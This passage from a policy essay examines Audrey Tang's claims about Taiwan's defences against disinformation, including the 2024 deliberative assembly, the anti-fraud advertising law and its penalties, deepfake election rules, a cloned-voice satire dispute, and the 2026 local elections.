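The government tried to reach everyone else partly with jokes. Tang's slogan for this is "humor over rumor", which means publishing something funny and truthful that spreads faster than the rumour. During the quarrel over masks, Tang and colleagues settled on a statement that both sides could accept, which was that a mask keeps your hands away from your mouth and reminds you to wash them. They put it on a picture of a Shiba Inu dog, which people shared because it was cute. Tang says tap-water use then rose.

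The water figures are weak evidence that the picture worked, because people had plenty of other reasons to wash their hands at the time. The approach was still sensible, because it gave both camps something useful to do without ruling on which was right. It would be harder to use against the forged DNA test about Lai's supposed child, where there is no obvious middle ground. It also depends on officials reacting quickly and on people trusting them, so citizens do not provide this defence alone.

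### The assembly of March 2024

Tang also wants citizens to help write the rules. On 23 March 2024, Tang's ministry, a Taiwanese university and Stanford University held an alignment assembly, which is an online deliberation about AI among people chosen to represent the population. The participants discussed how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. The assembly took place two months after the presidential election, so it cannot have helped to defend that election.

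The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%. They chose a group of respondents that matched the population by age, sex and place of residence. On the day, 447 people took part in 44 groups of about ten. Software managed speaking time, prompted quiet participants to speak and produced live transcripts, which language models could summarise.

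Tang says on archive.tw that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea went further. The organisers' records describe a more conventional procedure, in which participants rated policy options that the organisers had written in advance, once before the discussion and once after. According to Liu's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), each group also proposed two questions for a panel of experts.

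Tang puts support for the proposals at over 85%. Several results in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, its report on the event, are close to that:

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change during the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 points |
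| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 86.2% | −1.0 points |
| Platforms that harm it by misusing AI should pay substantial fines | 85.5% | −4.4 points |
| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 points |

Support for all four was higher before the deliberation. At least 71% of participants must have agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility and also that the government should, which suggests that many were approving anything that sounded protective. The large fall in support for disclosing algorithms is a better sign that the discussion made people think.

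When an interviewer asked in August 2025 whether some groups had been hard to bring in, Tang replied, "Not at all." But about 88% of the participants surveyed had a college or graduate degree. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for about 54%. Nobody came from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu.

Participants' trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2%, which fits Tang's belief that taking part builds trust. However, there was no comparison group, and the participants had volunteered to spend an afternoon on the ministry's project.

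Tang's largest claim is that the assembly led to legislation within months. In the August 2025 account, participants wanted advertisers to digitally sign political advertisements and platforms to pay for losses caused by unsigned ones. The legislature then passed the Digital Signature Act in May 2024 and an anti-fraud act in July.

The records from 2024 support this only in part. None of the survey questions in the ministry's report concerned liability for scam losses. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly* records that Tang presented the results to technology companies in April 2024. Tang asked them to label AI-generated material, cite sources and temporarily suspend users who persistently post deceptive content. Tang also mentioned digital signatures as a way to verify content, but did not mention compensation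 for victims. Participants may have raised compensation in their group discussions, which the survey would not have recorded. But Tang told the National Review that platforms were already liable by law in September 2023, six months before the assembly.

The ministry's own report also makes a weaker claim than Tang does. It describes the results as corresponding to an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed, so platform liability probably did not originate with the assembly. The assembly may have helped the bill through a legislature in which no party had a majority, but establishing that would take evidence from the legislators.

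### Who pays

All of this assumes that civic groups can keep up with the attacks. Wilson says they played a central role in 2024 but doubts that they can keep up. They have long relied on international donors, and global funding cuts in 2025 forced one regional group, the Asia Fact Check Lab, to close. Before the 2024 election, Doublethink Lab hired temporary fact-checkers, and MyGoPen was handling up to 3,000 claims a day that its staff still verified by hand, according to another Taipei Times article. Temporary staff will help less if AI agents allow influence campaigns to run all year. Wilson argues that more fact-checking and better prevention both require significant government support.

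Cofacts fits this description only in part. It runs on small donations, occasional grants and unpaid work, and in 2023 its core team founded an association to make fundraising easier. Because its costs are so low, it might survive losing a large donor more easily than losing its busiest volunteers.

State funding could damage the groups' independence, or at least their reputation for it. Wilson thinks foreign money has protected them and partly kept them out of party disputes over China. Even so, Chen notes that people online often question the impartiality of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, which gets money from foundations and project grants. If the cabinet paid for its work, any correction that helped the ruling party would look suspicious, even if no official had interfered. An opposition majority in the legislature might also try to cut the money.

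Relying on platforms instead is risky. Meta funds outside fact-checkers, and its partners in Taiwan include the Taiwan FactCheck Center and MyGoPen. But in early 2025 it announced that it would phase out the programme in the United States.

State grants for software, training or adult education would not involve officials in judging claims about candidates. Wilson suggests that a government programme to build public resilience could appeal across party lines. Paying for fact-checks during a campaign would be riskier, although that is when fact-checking groups most need extra staff.

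## Rules for senders, advertisers and platforms

Taiwan's government relies partly on citizens for this defence, but it also makes rules about who can send official messages, who can buy advertisements, and what platforms owe to people they expose to fraud. Tang defends these rules by arguing that they regulate who is speaking and how, not what anyone says. The most important of these laws passed after Tang left the ministry in May 2024, and Tang's successor, Huang Yen-nun, has been responsible for enforcing it.

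### A number only the government can use

In late 2023 Tang's ministry launched 111, a short number from which all government agencies can send text messages. Telephone companies ensure that nobody else can send from it, in Taiwan or abroad. Someone who receives a message claiming to be from the ministry through any other number can therefore reject it without studying the wording. Official web links also use a shared short address ending in gov.tw.

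In a New York Times interview that the Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang said AI had made it necessary to "flip the default". People used to assume that a stranger who wrote to them was human. Tang wants them to assume the sender is a bot until the sender proves otherwise, unless they have met or share contacts. The ministry chose text messages partly because they need little bandwidth and would still get through on a damaged network.

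The 111 number would be most useful in an emergency, when a false official order could do harm quickly. It is much less useful in an election campaign. The stories about Lai's supposed child did not claim to come from a ministry, and candidates and journalists cannot send messages from 111.

### What the anti-fraud law requires

Advertising worries Tang because it lets anyone with enough money reach a mass audience without persuading people to share the message. Tang says that around 2018, foreigners who could not legally donate to a Taiwanese campaign could buy targeted advertisements instead. Under public pressure, Facebook agreed to accept only domestic money for campaign advertisements and to publish who paid for them.

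Investment scams led to stricter rules. The Taipei Times reported that by 2023 criminals were running advertisements that falsely used the names of well-known people such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of July 2024 set general duties for large advertising platforms. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' criteria for which platforms the act covers (*一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準*) include whether monthly visitors exceed 5% of Taiwan's population. Threads became the seventh platform on the list of those covered in July 2025, after Google, YouTube, LINE, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Taipei Times.

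Since 1 January 2025 these platforms have had to verify both the person who places an advertisement and the person who pays for it, a check often called "know your customer", or KYC. Tang tends to describe it as a compulsory digital signature, but the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容* also lists other accepted methods. An advertiser can send an identity document and confirm it with a digital signature, a matching bank account, a live video call or a one-time password. A one-time password shows only that someone controls a particular phone or account.

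The platform must also label the advertisement, show who is behind it, and disclose any AI-generated likeness of a person. If the platform learns that an advertisement is fraudulent, or the authorities notify it of a suspected scam, it has 24 hours to remove or block the advertisement, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners. It must also suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period. The penalties below come from the text of the act in the official gazette, 總統府公報.

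| What the platform fails to do | Ordinary fine | Fine in serious cases | Must it compensate victims under the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify who places and pays for an advertisement | NT$200,000 to 5 million | NT$1 million to 25 million | No |
| Label it and show who is behind it | NT$200,000 to 5 million | NT$1 million to 25 million | No |
| Remove or block a scam advertisement in time after a notice | NT$500,000 to 10 million | NT$2.5 million to 100 million | Yes |
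| Suspend a scam advertiser's account when the police order it | NT$500,000 to 10 million | NT$2.5 million to 100 million | Yes |

In June 2025 Tang illustrated the law with an advertisement that Facebook runs without checking the advertiser. If someone then loses "five million dollars", Tang said, Facebook must pay a fine and is jointly liable for the five million. Tang did not name the currency in that interview, on archive.tw, but probably meant New Taiwan dollars. Five million of those is about US$159,000, a plausible loss for one victim, and Tang had used the local currency for a similar example in 2023. In an August 2025 interview, also on archive.tw, the example was a "US$4 million scam", about 25 times as much as NT$5 million.

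Under the act, a liable platform owes whatever the victim lost, rather than a fixed sum. The highest ordinary fine for failing to verify an advertiser is NT$5 million. That was also the amount above which fraudsters faced longer prison sentences, but the legislature lowered that threshold to NT$1 million in December 2025, according to the Taipei Times.

Tang's example also gets the cause of the liability wrong. If Facebook skips the identity check and a victim loses NT$5 million before Facebook knows that the advertisement is a scam, the ministry can fine Facebook, but the act's compensation rule does not apply. If the police report the advertisement, Facebook leaves it up for more than 24 hours, and the victim pays the scammers after that, Facebook shares liability with them. The victim can then claim the full NT$5 million from Facebook alone, which matters because the scammers may be impossible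 to find. Tang's 2023 example, in which the platform had ignored a warning, described the later act more accurately than the 2025 example did.

### Have scam advertisements disappeared?

In June 2025 Tang said that scam advertisements had fallen by over 90% and that people scrolling through Facebook or YouTube would see almost none. In another interview that year, Tang said there were "no deepfake scams anymore on social media in Taiwan". Tang did not give a source for either claim.

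The Ministry of Digital Affairs' records show that "none" is wrong, at least for scam advertisements in general. From May 2025, the Taipei city government sent Meta a notice about fraudulent advertisements every day or two. In June and July, the city reported that Meta had missed the 24-hour deadline. According to the ministry's *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*, the ministry fined Meta NT$2.5 million, bringing its total fines to NT$18.5 million, or about US$590,000. Meta explained that the notices came on paper, so its staff had to type in long web addresses and confused characters such as the number 1 and the letter l. The ministry has since let local governments report advertisements electronically.

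The 90% claim is harder to check. Counting the advertisements a platform removes would not verify it, because the count could rise if there were more scams or if the platform got better at finding them. In 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs was still asking platforms to strengthen identity checks on high-risk accounts.

An independent test gives better evidence that the checks make a difference. According to the Taipei Times, a reporter who tried to buy fake scam advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2025 could not choose Taiwan or Singapore, because both require verification, but could choose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil. The test does not show what a scammer with a verified account or someone else's identity papers could do.

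Internal Meta documents reviewed by Reuters suggest that verification has a smaller effect than Tang claims. In Meta's tests, it immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the countries involved. The fall in Taiwan may have been larger because Taiwan also has fines and liability for losses. But some of the harm moves elsewhere, because Meta continued to show the blocked advertisements in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India, according to the Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025).

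Outsiders could try to count advertisements in Meta's public Ad Library, but the same investigation found that Meta had been cleaning up the library's search results. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called this "regulatory theater". The law has probably reduced scam advertising in Taiwan, perhaps by a lot, but there is no good public evidence for the 90% figure.

### Why politics is different

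Tang's figure, even if it is right, covers only scammers who buy advertisements. Most of the fakes in the 2024 campaign spread through ordinary posts, videos and shares. Tang has said that there must be a real person behind an advertisement and "not half a million puppet accounts", but the act does not require platforms to verify who is behind unpaid posts, so puppet accounts can still make them.

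Liability also works well for fraud because the victim's bank statement shows the loss. Someone who changes their vote because of a fake recording has no comparable loss to claim, and may never learn that the recording was fake. Without such claims, a platform has less financial reason to act.

The checks are useful because they make covert political advertising harder. The Chinese network that Meta removed in late 2025 had spent about $15,000 on advertisements. But an operator can ask a Taiwanese citizen to place the advertisement, and the platform would then verify a real, local person. In *詐欺犯罪危害防制條例「類落地」條款之法制建構與前瞻*, the legal scholar 羅 praises the anti-fraud act but argues that Taiwan's laws against foreign disinformation have not kept pace with it. The Anti-Infiltration Act restricts foreign interference in elections, but 羅 finds that it still lacks clear rules on political advertising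 and false information spread through local agents.

### Does Taiwan take content down?

In the June 2025 interview Tang said, "In Taiwan, we basically do not practice content takedown." Tang acknowledged laws against material such as child sexual abuse images and described the anti-fraud act as a restriction on illegal behaviour.

This is hard to reconcile with the duty to remove scam advertisements within 24 hours, which the ministry itself calls "takedown of fraudulent content". Platforms must also restrict or remove any other content if the police or a regulator notifies them that it is suspected of involving fraud. The act does not require a court order first.

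Tang has a point that fraud is an act, not an opinion, and a law against it can apply equally to supporters of every party. But someone usually has to read an advertisement to decide whether it is a scam, and a platform that removes the advertisement is removing content. Tang would be more accurate to say that Taiwan avoids removing political opinions.

In 2022 the government proposed a more general law, the Digital Intermediary Services Act, modelled on the European Union's Digital Services Act, but withdrew it because the public feared censorship, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, and the authorities jailed and killed dissidents. That history is also why Tang opposes censorship and bans on social media. The laws that followed dealt with narrower problems, including fraud,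 intimate images and election deepfakes.

Under the anti-fraud act, the ministry can also act against a whole platform for a serious violation, such as repeatedly ignoring removal notices. It can convene a panel of experts and order internet providers to slow the platform's traffic, then to block it if the platform still does not comply. Tang often gives TikTok as the example. The act left the starting date for slowing and blocking to the cabinet, and the detailed criteria were still pending in June 2025, according to Winkler Partners, although Tang has said that the rule took effect in 2024.

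Slowing a platform affects every lawful post on it. Users would find it harder to post and read, even though Tang can reasonably say that the measure targets the company's conduct and not their opinions.

The existing restrictions on TikTok fit Tang's principle better. Taiwan bans the app in the public sector, in schools, and in public venues that the government runs or contracts out, such as train stations. It does so because a foreign adversary controls the product, regardless of what users post. Adults can use it on their own phones and networks. Tang would rather make it easier to leave TikTok, and supports a Utah law that requires platforms to keep forwarding content and reactions to users who have moved to another platform.

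In December 2025, Taiwan reportedly ordered a block on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, which would be much closer to a ban. The anti-fraud act gives the police and regulators a separate emergency power to make internet providers cut off fraudulent websites. Using such a power against a whole social network would block cooking tips and political opinions along with the scams. Blocking Xiaohongshu for everyone would also be hard to reconcile with Tang's comment in August 2025 that Taiwan was "rare" for not banning TikTok outright.

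### The election law that nobody used

In May 2023 Taiwan's legislature amended the election laws to deal with deepfakes of candidates. A candidate can ask the police to analyse a recording. If the police confirm that it is a deepfake, the candidate can demand that platforms remove it, and platforms that don't comply within two days face a fine. This is a takedown rule for political material, but it depends on whether the recording is genuine, not whether its message is true.

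The Central Election Commission must receive a copy of every removal request, but by May 2026 it had received none. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) attributes this to the law's design. Only candidates, prospective candidates and people involved in a recall vote can request removal, and only after the official election notice, which usually comes 40 to 120 days before the vote. The fake Ko Wen-je audio of August 2023 appeared too early for a request.

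It is also hard to prove that a recording is fake. In 2023 a video appeared to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice premier, entering a hotel room with a woman, and the police said they could not conclusively prove it was fake. Lin adds that the law has no objective standard for what counts as a convincing deepfake, so the police have to separate deception from satire.

Speed is another likely problem. Investigators took nine days to assess the Ko audio. If the police took as long and the platform then used its full two days, a fake could stay up for 11 days. The altered video of Lai's supposed confession appeared four days before the 2024 vote. A candidate in that position would do better to deny the story at once and ask the platform to apply its own rules.

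The lack of requests therefore does not show that there were no deepfakes or that the law deterred them. Lin wants an effective law, but one that covered more people for longer would also give the police more chances to interfere with political speech. A dispute in July 2026 showed how such interference might happen.

### The president's cloned voice

On 24 July 2026 Wei Chun-yu, a satirist and former KMT official, released a video in which a voice almost identical to President Lai's introduced itself as benzopyrene, a carcinogen. The government was facing criticism over contaminated cooking oil, and the video promoted a KMT protest the next day. Wei said police came to his home within two days to ask whether the video was his and whether he would remove it. The National Police Agency said the officers only wanted to verify facts and did not ask him to remove it.

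The Criminal Investigation Bureau found signs that AI had generated the voice. The Interior Ministry said the video might involve forgery, defamation and violations of personal-data law. The Presidential Office argued that the law protects parody but not the use of someone's voice without permission. The KMT accused the government of selective enforcement and attempted censorship. The video was still online in October, according to Lin.

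The 2023 election law did not apply because Lai was not a candidate in the local elections and the video appeared 127 days before the vote. But the dispute shows a weakness in regulating who speaks and not what they say. Satirists often make a point by speaking as someone else, so banning the impersonation also bans the satire. Few listeners are likely to have believed that the president was confessing to being a carcinogen. But the same cloning software could produce a believable confession, and someone would have to consider what the voice says to tell the two apart.

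The Presidential Office's rule would give politicians a veto over cloned-voice satire about themselves. Even if the police never asked for a removal, a visit from them could make other satirists more cautious. A duty to disclose that a voice is synthetic, similar to the rule for AI-generated likenesses in advertisements, would do less damage. It would leave the joke online and still help people who had misunderstood it.

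### Policing the 2026 local elections

The DPP warned in August 2026 that Beijing might use AI to impersonate Taiwanese users and release fabricated recordings shortly before the vote on 28 November, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026). The KMT had said in February that it opposed outside interference.

By 16 November the police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation, and the number had risen quickly in October and November. Chew reported that the police passed 145 cases, with 193 Taiwanese suspects, to judicial authorities for further investigation. The most common type was smearing candidates and people close to them. Others included invented polls, false information about how to vote, rumours of election fraud, and impersonation of candidates, agencies or news organisations.

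These cases are difficult to fit into Tang's account because impersonation concerns who is speaking, while police investigating a smear or a fraud rumour have to judge what was said. The people police can reach are also mostly in Taiwan. The police said that foreign forces were spreading disinformation too, but all 193 suspects were Taiwanese. Referral does not mean conviction, and the total does not show how many people saw or believed the false claims.

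The KMT won 11 of the 22 city and county governments, including Taipei and New Taipei. The DPP won ten, up from five in 2022, and an independent won one. The DPP received more votes overall, 48.04% to the KMT's 46.86%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026). Puma Shen, the DPP candidate in Taipei whose supposed fan posters had caused suspicion in October, lost by about eight points.

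Neither the DPP's gains nor Shen's defeat establishes whether Chinese interference worked. ASPI's *Making sense of Taiwan's local elections* (2026) reports that China was barely a topic in the campaign. Taiwan's economy was also growing at its fastest rate in nearly half a century, which may have helped the ruling party. In Taipei, which has long leaned towards the KMT, the TPP supported Shen's opponent.

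In an early assessment reported in *What to Know About Taiwan's 2026 Local Election Outcomes* (Ronkin, 2026), the Stanford sociologist Pei-Chia Lan considered the election a victory for democracy and pointed to a national turnout of 65%. But she said that disinformation spread quickly, both from abroad, especially China, and from campaigns and supporters in Taiwan. She did not estimate its effect on the vote.

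Lan was particularly concerned about Threads, saying its algorithms had amplified emotional posts and deepened polarisation. In June 2025 Tang had recommended Threads as a much healthier alternative to TikTok, because its users can exchange posts with people on other networks. That may make Threads easier to leave, but it does not stop the platform from promoting angry posts. The identity checks that have applied to Threads since July 2025 cover only advertisers, so they do not prevent this either.
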